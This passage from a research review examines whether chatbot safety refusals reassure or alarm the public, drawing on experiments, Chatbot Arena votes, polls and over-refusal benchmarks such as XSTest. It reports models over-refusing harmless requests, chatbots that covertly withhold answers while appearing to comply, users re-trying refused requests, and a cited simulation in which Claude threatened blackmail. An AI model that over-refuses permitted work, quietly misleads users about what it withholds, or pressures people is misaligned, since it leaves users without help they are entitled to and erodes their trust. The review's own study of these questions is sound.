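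In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling some headlines "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" did not significantly change belief in the unlabeled ones. In the second experiment, the estimated rise was 0.04 on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.11. The rise that Pennycook's team found in their first experiment is well inside that range when both are measured as a share of their scales.

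One of their results is harder to reconcile with the model. In one group, every false headline carried a "False" label, which gave participants the best possible reason to trust the rest, but belief in the unlabeled true headlines did not rise significantly. This is only mild evidence against the effect, because participants could not know that every false headline was labeled, and the group was much smaller than those in Pennycook's first experiment.

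These tests neither contradict nor independently confirm the original finding, but recent papers sometimes present the effect as settled. For example, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) state in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that unlabeled items gain credibility when only some items carry a warning. A fairer reading is that the effect probably exists, is usually small, and grows when the warnings are conspicuous.

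### Labels on AI-generated images

The strongest recent sign of something similar comes from a study of labels on AI-generated images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the posts made a true claim and half a false one, and each half had six AI-generated images and six human-made ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the last group, the researchers deliberately mislabeled a third of the posts.

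The labels indicated only where an image came from, but people used them to judge whether the claim was true. They became better at rejecting false claims with AI images but worse at accepting true ones. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group that saw none.

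Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest the implied truth effect and distraction as possible explanations for the extra belief in false claims with human-made images. Labels may distract people by drawing their attention to AI fakes and away from older kinds of deception. The implied truth effect should also have raised belief in true claims with human-made images, but that belief did not measurably rise, so the explanation remains uncertain.

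People's answers about the labels did not match how they used them. Among those who saw only perfectly accurate labels, 67.3% reported noticing AI images without one. The wording of the question may have encouraged that answer, but many of these people evidently doubted the labels, and the group still relied on them. About three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. So even if most people in a survey express doubts about a safeguard, they may still have false confidence in it.

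A chatbot's own answers can raise the same problem. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a language model's answer where the model's uncertainty appears high, and warns that users may assume the rest has been checked. The tool does worst on errors that the model repeats with complete consistency, because it reads consistency as certainty, so some of the most misleading statements would not be highlighted. The paper did not test how users respond.

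### When trust changes and behavior does not

Refusals may change what people believe about a chatbot without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Above the chat, participants saw either no banner, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

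The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also made people see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but did not significantly change how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The researchers counted a null result as evidence of no meaningful effect only if the margin of error excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The margins for the two explicit warnings extended to 0.19 and 0.20 for people's belief that they were in the right, so a modest benefit is possible. The evidence of no meaningful effect on making amends is stronger for the most severe warning, whose margin stopped at 0.09.

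Other experiments have found similarly narrow effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, and it persuaded them about equally well whether the researchers attributed it to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Labeling the article as written by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. The label did not change support for the policy or general concern about online misinformation.

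Wang and colleagues did not ask about unlabeled articles, so their null results are not evidence against the implied truth effect. The results are relevant to the last step in the critics' argument, from beliefs to policy, because if one label does not change people's general concern about misinformation, one refusal may not change their general concern about AI. But people see refusals repeatedly over months, longer than anyone in these experiments saw labels.

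### How refusals differ from warnings

A fact-check label concerns whether a headline is true, while a refusal concerns whether an answer could do harm, so people may draw quite different conclusions from the two. People respond differently even to different labels on the same kind of content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that labels about content's potential to mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation than labels about how the content was made.

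Readers usually do not know whether a headline is true, so a missing label can be useful evidence. But chatbot users write their own requests and generally know whether they mean any harm, so they learn nothing new about their intentions when the chatbot answers. Inferring safety from the lack of a refusal matters more when they think about other people's requests. For example, a parent might assume that a chatbot would have refused anything dangerous a child asked, or a voter might assume the same about a terrorist. The headline experiments did not test such judgments. Experiments on refusals themselves, including one with 599 participants, are more direct evidence.

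Readers in the headline experiments could not tell whether anyone had checked an unlabeled item. Users of Fable 5 who assumed that Anthropic had checked an answered request were right, because the company screened every prompt meant for the model, but they did not know how much the screening missed. A "TRUE" label shows readers that somebody has checked a headline, but marking every answered request "checked and allowed" would not show users how good the check was, and might add to false confidence.

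## Experiments on how people react to chatbot refusals

Only a few researchers have shown people a chatbot's refusals and asked for their reactions. They have mostly asked whether the refusals were annoying, but one team also tested whether people trust a chatbot's answers more after seeing it decline some questions. Such an effect would resemble the implied truth effect, and it is closer to what critics fear about refusals.

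### Wrong answers and no answers

For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a chatbot's replies to 18 questions about everyday facts, such as what happens if you swallow gum or whether lawyers may lie for their clients. The researchers had prepared the replies with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an animation typed each one out as if the chatbot were writing it live. Half of the answers were correct and the rest were hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by an AI model. Participants did not know which were which.

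One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals among the 18 replies, and the other two groups saw four. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question", with trivial variations. Half of the groups that saw refusals were also given a reason, which was either that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. If the chatbot had given an answer, they also rated the answer's accuracy on a similar scale.

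| Group | Satisfaction with correct answers | Satisfaction with false answers | Satisfaction with refusals | Rated accuracy of correct answers | Rated accuracy of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| 2 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| 2 refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| 4 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
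| 4 refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants partly recognized the false answers, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. They still found a false answer much more satisfying than a refusal. Nahar and colleagues point out that developers use human ratings to train models, so ratings like these could teach a model to guess when it should decline to answer.

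The irritation did not measurably lower participants' opinion of the chatbot as a whole. At the end, they rated it on 13 measures, including competence, trustworthiness and whether they intended to use it again. The chatbots that refused scored 0.09 points lower on average than the one that never did, a difference well within chance. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred the chatbot that never refused, by 0.41 points. So someone can find a refusal nearly worthless without thinking less of the system that produced it, which is a reason not to infer too much from complaints about refusals.

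### Do refusals make the other answers more believable?

If refusals reassure people, it is presumably because people generalize from the requests they see a chatbot decline to those they don't see or can't judge. Nahar and colleagues tested a version of this reasoning. People who see a chatbot decline some questions might assume it answers only when it is sure, and would then rate its remaining answers as more accurate.

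Seeing refusals did not significantly change how participants rated the chatbot's answers. On average, participants who saw some refusals rated correct answers 0.08 points lower and false answers 0.04 points higher than those who saw none. Participants also estimated how confident the chatbot was in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those estimates differed by less than four points between the chatbots that refused and the one that did not, which was also not a significant difference.

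In every group, exactly half of the answers were false, so the chatbots that refused some questions were no more reliable on the questions they answered. Trusting them more because of the refusals would have been false confidence, and on average participants showed no sign of it.

This result counts against the claim that refusals reassure people, because the experiment gave that effect a fair chance to appear. The refusals and answers came from the same chatbot within about 15 minutes. The chatbot gave the quality of the evidence as its reason for refusing, which should be especially likely to suggest care about accuracy. In two of the groups, it refused 22% of the questions, so people almost certainly noticed. If refusing automatically made a system look careful, people should have seen its answers as somewhat more careful too.

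This evidence is only partly relevant, though, because the refusals concerned missing knowledge rather than danger. "I couldn't find enough information" is an admission of weakness, whereas "I won't help with that because it could hurt someone" suggests that the company has set a rule and the model obeys it. A person could infer nothing about the chatbot's other answers from the first kind of refusal and still take the second as evidence that the chatbot is under control.

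Participants also rated accuracy, not risk. Most people have some idea of what happens to swallowed gum, so they could judge the answer itself and had little need for other clues. An ordinary user has no way to judge whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, so visible refusals may have more influence on how they see that risk.

Nahar and colleagues also had far too few people, about 120 in each group, to detect an effect as small as the one in the first headline experiment by Pennycook's team, which would be roughly 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Their published figures imply that refusals could have done anything from lowering the rated accuracy of false answers by about 0.1 points to raising it by about 0.2. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but little evidence about a small one. Nearly three-quarters of the participants also used AI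 tools at least a few times a week, so many of them probably had settled opinions that 18 questions would not shift.

In one item of the closing questionnaire, participants rated how far they agreed that they feel "reassured" when AI systems acknowledge their limits instead of guessing. The average was 3.72 out of 5, which looks like mild agreement. However, the paper marks this item as reverse-coded, meaning the researchers flipped the scale at some stage, and it is unclear whether the average comes from before or after the flip. Even if most participants did agree, they were welcoming honesty about ignorance, which is different from saying that dangerous abilities are under control.

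### How the wording changes the reaction

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them, but only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 replies, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The reasons did not improve people's overall rating of the chatbot at either frequency, and even 1.91 was more than a point below people's satisfaction with false answers.

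An earlier paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), tested several styles of denial on about 105 participants and had similar results. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, participants found brief denials without a justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones.

Neither finding shows whether people feel safer after an explanation. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer, because the refusals in its experiment concerned possible harm. In the experiment, 480 Americans each put two questions to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a participant asked how to make fire without matches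 either as a camper or as a criminal who might need to destroy evidence.

Every question was harmless on its face, and the chatbot replied in one of five styles. It could answer in full, refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, or refuse and offer something related. In the fifth style, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, the chatbot seems to cooperate but stays vague and never mentions that it is holding anything back. For some participants, the chatbots gave full answers when the motive was harmless and withheld them when it was harmful, while for the others it was the reverse. The averages below, on scales from 1 to 7, are calculated from the effects the researchers reported.

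| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.51 |

The ethics ratings are the most relevant to the critics' argument. Participants rated a flat refusal 2.4 points less ethically appropriate than a full answer, and the gap was 2.3 points when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. If they had taken refusals as the mark of a responsible system, they should have rated them at least as highly as full answers. The results fit the view that refusals make AI safety look foolish better than the view that refusals reassure people.

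But the questions in this experiment were so innocent that any refusal would look odd. One was "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", which the participant asked while playing either a nutritionist or someone preparing a misleading advertisement. The chatbot could not know the motive, so its refusals looked much like the over-refusals people complain about in real products. Participants also judged refusals of their own requests, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that everyone stayed in role. A newspaper reader who learns that a chatbot refused to help a stranger build a bomb might judge the refusal very differently.

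Participants liked partial compliance best of the four ways of withholding an answer, but it was also the hardest to spot. When asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they rated partial compliance only 1.3 points below a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a flat refusal. A company that followed its users' preferences would therefore make its safeguards less visible. Users would then have fewer refusals to draw conclusions from, but they might also mistake a deliberately vague answer for the best the model could do.

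### How users vote and whether they stay

Experiments with paid participants are limited because nobody in them really needs the chatbot's answer. Two researchers have studied the reactions of people who brought their own requests to a chatbot.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a request, see replies from two models and choose the better one. Pasch set out two opposite predictions: refusals on ethical grounds might annoy people more than technical ones because they seem to judge the user, or less because users could see them as legitimate safeguards and a sign of a well-behaved system. The second prediction is a mild form of the reassurance claim.

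In nearly 50,000 comparisons where users voted between two chatbot replies, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8% (voters could also call a tie). Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. Voters were more lenient when the request was plainly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

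These differences are large, but the votes record only which response people preferred, not how safe they thought each model was. Someone might conclude from a refusal that a model is very safe and still vote for the other model because it did the job. The comparison between ethical and technical refusals is also less reliable than it looks, because the two follow different kinds of request, and people who ask for something illicit may be harder to please with any refusal. The votes do show that users' approval of a safeguard, if they feel any, rarely outweighs their wish for an answer. Users' greater leniency toward refusals of sensitive requests also suggests that many of them distinguish between a justified refusal and a silly one.

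Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people did after a refusal rather than what they thought of it. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so a model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer to a closely similar request. The data came from logs of real conversations with 15 older models.

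Kireyev obtained 13 estimates precise enough to use, counting some models twice because they appeared in two sets of conversations. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. One of these, for GPT-3.5, was in the direction of more messages after a refusal, which Kireyev attributed to persistent users trying the refused request again, but its margin of error was very wide.

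A user who leaves may be bored or offended, or may accept that the chatbot was right, and the logs don't record which. Users who try again are more informative because they act as though a second attempt might work, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that chatbots are firmly controlled. But they are a self-selected group, and people who rarely ask for anything a chatbot would refuse never learn how easily some refusals can be overcome. If false confidence is common anywhere, it is more likely to be among those people than among the users in Kireyev's logs, all of whom had sent requests that a screening program marked as at least slightly risky.

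### Refusals to people in distress

A refusal can matter much more to someone seeking emotional support from a chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots this way and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study was not an experiment, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves.

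In the survey, both groups read accounts of refusals taken from news reports and Reddit posts, and rated the psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups rated the long-term impact higher than the short-term impact (4.07 versus 3.49). Most of the accounts described bad experiences, because people seldom go online to describe a refusal they were happy with, so typical refusals might have scored higher.

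The interviews reveal more about what people infer from refusals. One man felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot would not help him in an online quarrel, even though he knew it was "just the machine with safety protocols". Another was chatting about how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot told him it could not give medical advice. He began to wonder how somebody might use what he had told it. A third interviewee described flat refusals as "corporate". These reactions are closest to suspicion of the company's motives, rather than reassurance or alarm about what the model can do.

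Opinions could also change. When ChatGPT told one user to seek help, he felt angry and sad, "like I was losing a friend", but he later decided that it had been right. Experiments that collect ratings seconds after each reply would miss this change. The professionals, who had not been turned away by a chatbot, generally supported sending people in crisis to human care, though they criticized how chatbots do it. Most of the public and nearly all policymakers also judge refusals without having received one, so studies of annoyed users may be a poor guide to what they think.

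Six users who volunteered to discuss painful experiences cannot represent chatbot users in general. Refusing someone who wants comfort is also very different from refusing someone who wants a weapon. The interviews are useful mainly because they let people describe their reactions in their own words.

### The experiment that is missing

No known experiment has measured what people believe about a model's dangerous capabilities, the company's control over it or the need for regulation after they see it refuse requests on safety grounds. Kireyev's November 2026 review of earlier work names only three studies of how users react to refusals, by Wester and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Pasch. Zheng and colleagues' questionnaire covered ten reactions, from helpfulness to frustration, but none of these beliefs. Pasch's data consisted only of votes. Wester and colleagues report results on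 frustration, usefulness and similar reactions. Kireyev's review omits a paper that Nahar and colleagues had finished two months earlier, so reviewers may also have overlooked a relevant experiment.

The critics' central claim is therefore untested, and so is the rival claim that refusals alarm people. The existing studies are more relevant to the idea that refusals make AI safety look foolish, but they only partly support it. People dislike refusals and often think them inappropriate, but Nahar and colleagues found no general drop in users' opinion of the system, and nobody asked whether annoyed users took AI risks less seriously as a result.

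The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could show one group only ordinary answers, a second group a chatbot refusing requests about weapons, and a third group the chatbot refusing harmless questions about biology. They could then ask participants for an estimate that can be checked against tests of the same chatbot, such as how many out of 100 people trying to get dangerous help from it would succeed. Some participants should read about someone else's refused request instead of making one themselves, because that is how most voters and officials learn about refusals.

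The main practical requirement is a larger sample. Researchers would need about 540 people in each group, more than four times as many as Nahar and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the loss of trust caused by warnings about flattering chatbots. They would also have to show participants refusals more than once, over weeks if possible.

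## What opinion surveys show about public confidence

Pollsters find very little public confidence in the companies that build AI. If refusals had persuaded most people that AI is under control, that confidence should be high. Polls cannot show what caused an opinion, and pollsters rarely ask about refusals, but the results do limit how widespread the reassurance can be.

The most useful survey for this purpose comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization that recruits its panel at random. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported the results that June.

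### More use, no more confidence

Almost half of the adults (49%) said they use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Yet only 16% of Americans thought AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be positive, while 40% thought it would be negative and 31% expected equal amounts of both. They were less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, which 23% expected to be positive and 31% negative. Most (63%) said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Opinion on that point seems steady, since Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% from a different pollster in October.

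Pew also asked how confident people were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and that the government would regulate it effectively.

| Confidence | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Some | 24% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Not too much or none | 59% | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

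The question about companies is more relevant because companies decide what their chatbots refuse. Chatbot use rose by about half between the two surveys, so many more people had the chance to encounter a refusal, yet confidence in companies did not change. This is only mild evidence against the critics' claim, because other events in those 18 months, such as bad news about AI, could have offset some reassurance from refusals.

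Confidence in the government seems to depend largely on who is in office. After the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at nearly the same rate, so refusals probably don't explain the split. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a similar pattern, with Republicans divided and everyone else mostly doubtful.

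### Who could have seen a refusal

When Pew Research Center asked Americans to name the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). How chatbots behave could therefore plausibly affect what people think of AI as a whole.

Half of American adults do not use chatbots, so they can learn about refusals only from other people or the news. Only 24% of adults use one daily. The most common use is searching for information (42% of all adults), which rarely leads to a refusal, although the 20% who ask for medical advice may see refusals more often. Claude's blocked biology questions became a running joke, but only 6% of adults said they used Claude at the time of the survey, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

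These figures depend on question wording and on the sample. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of US adults conducted for Elon University three months later, in which 65% said they had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week. Growth in use alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference from Pew's 49% who ever use a chatbot.

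### Comparing users with non-users

One way to test the critics' claim is to compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. Pew surveyed 2,605 users and 2,502 non-users, but its detailed tables on AI's future impact don't report the two groups separately. They do break down answers by how much people had heard about AI. Those who had heard a lot were slightly more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a positive effect on society (20% versus 13%), and about as likely to expect a negative one (39% versus 41%).

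Another rough check is to see whether the groups that use chatbots most are also the most positive about AI.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on society | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 30% | 24% |
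| All adults | 49% | 16% | 40% |

Groups that use chatbots more are not consistently more hopeful about AI. Adults under 30 use chatbots exactly as much as people with high incomes do, but are far more pessimistic. Asian adults use them most and are the most hopeful. These averages are weak evidence about individuals, since the young people who avoid chatbots might account for much of the pessimism in their age group.

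People who distrust AI tend to stay away from it, so even a clear gap in confidence between chatbot users and non-users would not show that refusals caused it. When Pew asked non-users why they did not use chatbots, 54% gave worry about their personal information as a major reason and 45% said they did not trust the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 adults distrust AI companies, and that 12 of those 40 use chatbots, compared with 37 of the other 60. Then 24% of users (12 out of 49) and 55% of non-users (28 out of 51) would distrust the companies, a gap of about 30 points, even if using a chatbot had changed nobody's mind.

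Users get useful answers, wrong answers and flattery as well as refusals, and any of these could affect their trust in the company. Researchers would learn more by interviewing the same people before and after they start using chatbots, and asking how often a chatbot has refused them and what they had asked for. Pew could do this fairly easily because it surveys a standing panel.

### What pollsters ask about safeguards

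Pollsters have mostly asked people what protection they want from AI, and seldom what protection they think they already have. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is typical. It reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight of AI. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. In the poll, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Given a choice, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards, which were described as including preventing the use of AI to create biological weapons, and 8% preferred no regulation. And 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

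Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose an off switch, and the group's own results vary considerably with wording. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Even the lowest figure is a majority, though, and if refusals had made the public complacent, support for new rules should be lower. The off-switch result does not show whether voters think companies can already shut down their systems. Some may believe that they cannot, while others may assume that they can and want the law to guarantee it.

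Comparisons between age groups also call for caution. In the institute's poll, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over, whereas in Pew's survey the youngest adults were the most negative. The two organizations asked different questions of different populations, and Pew's older respondents were more often unsure.

A poll of 1,690 adults that June came closer to measuring views on existing protection. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of respondents wanted companies to be required to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. Only 9% thought the rules that AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. When asked who they trusted more to determine if a particular model was safe, 30% chose the US government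 and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

In Rainie and Anderson's survey, half of respondents were not confident that most people would use AI "appropriately and effectively", and 15% were confident. This question doesn't measure trust in safeguards, because someone who expects other people to misuse AI may still believe that a chatbot would refuse to help them do it.

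The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human terms had little or no immediate effect on people's views. It included the closest available question to one about misuse: how far testing an AI system can prevent its use for harmful purposes. A separate group of 97 Americans answered questions of this kind before and after reading several pages on the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's account of a simulation in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Their confidence in safety testing fell. The researchers calculated that the data were about 37 times as likely if average confidence had changed as if it had not.

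That suggests people's beliefs about safeguards can shift within an hour. However, Hou and colleagues used different questions on testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the fall. Their finding that views of AI's overall effect on society also became more negative is firmer, because that question stayed the same. A question about what testing can prevent also doesn't measure how much people think today's chatbots do prevent. Researchers still lack a national poll on how likely people think a chatbot is to help someone who wants to cause harm. They could compare the answers with the results of real tests.

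### Trusting the product and fearing the technology

People can worry about AI in general while trusting the chatbot they use. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. They found that 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of what chatbots told them about health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers but less than experts.

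The sample matched the British population in age, gender and region, but 59% of respondents had a university degree and all had signed up to take online surveys, so the true level of trust may be lower. Another limitation is that the questions were about accuracy, and a person may rely on a chatbot for legal information without having any view on whether it would help a criminal.

Other surveys have found the same mixture. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that even Britons with good personal experiences of AI remain concerned about its effect on society. Most of Rainie and Anderson's respondents felt generally positive about their own use, yet 69% said AI would weaken the bonds between people. In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) drew on a survey of 1,454 people about chatbots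 specifically, and more than 70% were concerned about every major risk listed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of people in the UK said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

Many of these worries are unrelated to the harms refusals are meant to prevent. The Canadians were concerned about misinformation (81%), privacy (79%) and the loss of critical thinking (79%). In Pew's survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) lists jobs as a leading concern. Someone worried about their job and privacy may still assume that no chatbot would help make a bomb.

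### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

To study why some dangers frighten people much more than others, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from nuclear power to handguns and X-rays, on qualities such as how new and how frightening they were. Psychologists call this approach the psychometric paradigm. In a 1987 article, *Perception of Risk*, Slovic explained that most of the ratings could be reduced to two factors. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those they harm. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood.

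Ordinary people's fears match death statistics much less closely than experts' risk judgments do. The college students surveyed ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as a typical case of a hazard that people see as new and hard to control. A refusal could affect each of these perceptions, but not always in the direction that critics expect:

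- **Control.** A refusal may suggest that the company controls the model. But Slovic and his colleagues were partly interested in whether people can protect *themselves*, as a careful driver can. A filter that users can neither inspect nor adjust gives them no such power.
- **Dread.** A refusal probably raises dread only if the refused subject is itself frightening.
- **Unfamiliarity.** The same polite message, seen many times, may make the danger seem routine. A refusal that makes no sense may instead suggest that even the company does not understand its own system.

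Slovic's account does not predict whether refusals reassure or alarm people overall, but his later work on trust gives a reason to doubt that reassurance would last. When he asked students how various news stories about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, they generally said bad news would affect it more than good news would. One widely reported bypass might therefore undo the reassurance from many refusals.

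Fear of AI may also have little to do with AI itself. Rafe and colleagues sorted the 5,255 adults in an earlier Pew survey into four groups by their views on AI's risks, and the most worried group made up 29%. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local road dangers such as speeding and drunk driving. Chatbot refusals can't explain opinions about speeding, so some people apparently see more danger everywhere or choose stronger answers in surveys. A few refusals are unlikely to change that.

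### What low confidence rules out

Polls show that the public is not broadly reassured about AI. Only 8% of American adults have at least quite a bit of confidence in AI companies, so even if refusals had produced all of that confidence, they would have convinced only about one adult in twelve. The polls also show no sign that the public has lost interest in regulation, which is the effect of false confidence that critics fear most.

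The polls do not rule out that people would worry even more if chatbots never refused anything. For example, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in AI companies might be 65% instead of 59%. No poll can detect such a difference, because nobody has surveyed a country where chatbots answer everything. The experiments on refusals cannot show it either, because they measured annoyance and trust in answers rather than worry about AI.

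Low confidence can also be false confidence. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot's safeguards would stop half of all determined attackers. They would be unlikely to tell a pollster they had a great deal of confidence in the company, but if the safeguards stop only one attacker in ten, they overestimate their protection fivefold. Similarly, many Americans who doubted airport screening in 2015 probably still overestimated how much it caught.

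People who expect AI to be bad for society could still misplace their trust in particular products. The 56% of Americans who had no opinion on whom to trust about the safety of one model may have little to go on besides what they have seen a chatbot do.

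## Refusals of harmless requests: error rates and ridicule

The refusals people remember and share are often the silliest ones. Someone who sees a silly refusal may conclude that the model's safeguards are strict. That conclusion is partly right if models that refuse harmless requests also refuse more of the harmful ones, but it is false confidence if the two are unrelated. Researchers have measured both kinds of refusal in the same models since 2023.

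### Measuring over-refusal

Ordinary conversations contain too few refusals to measure over-refusal well, so researchers write harmless requests that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 of each of ten kinds. Some use a violent word innocently, as in "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program written in the Python language. Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime or the private details of fictional characters. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these requests, so the researchers also wrote 200 harmful ones by changing as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

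They tested three models, two of them both with and without safety instructions (text that a developer places before the user's first message). The table shows how often each refused outright, and excludes partial refusals, in which a model objected but still gave some of the answer.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety instructions | 38% | 99.5% |
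| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B without them | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Safety instructions made both Llama 2 and Mistral 7B refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. But GPT-4 refused as many harmful requests as Llama 2 did without those instructions, and fewer than half as many harmless ones. So even in 2023, a company could get strong protection against crude harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones.

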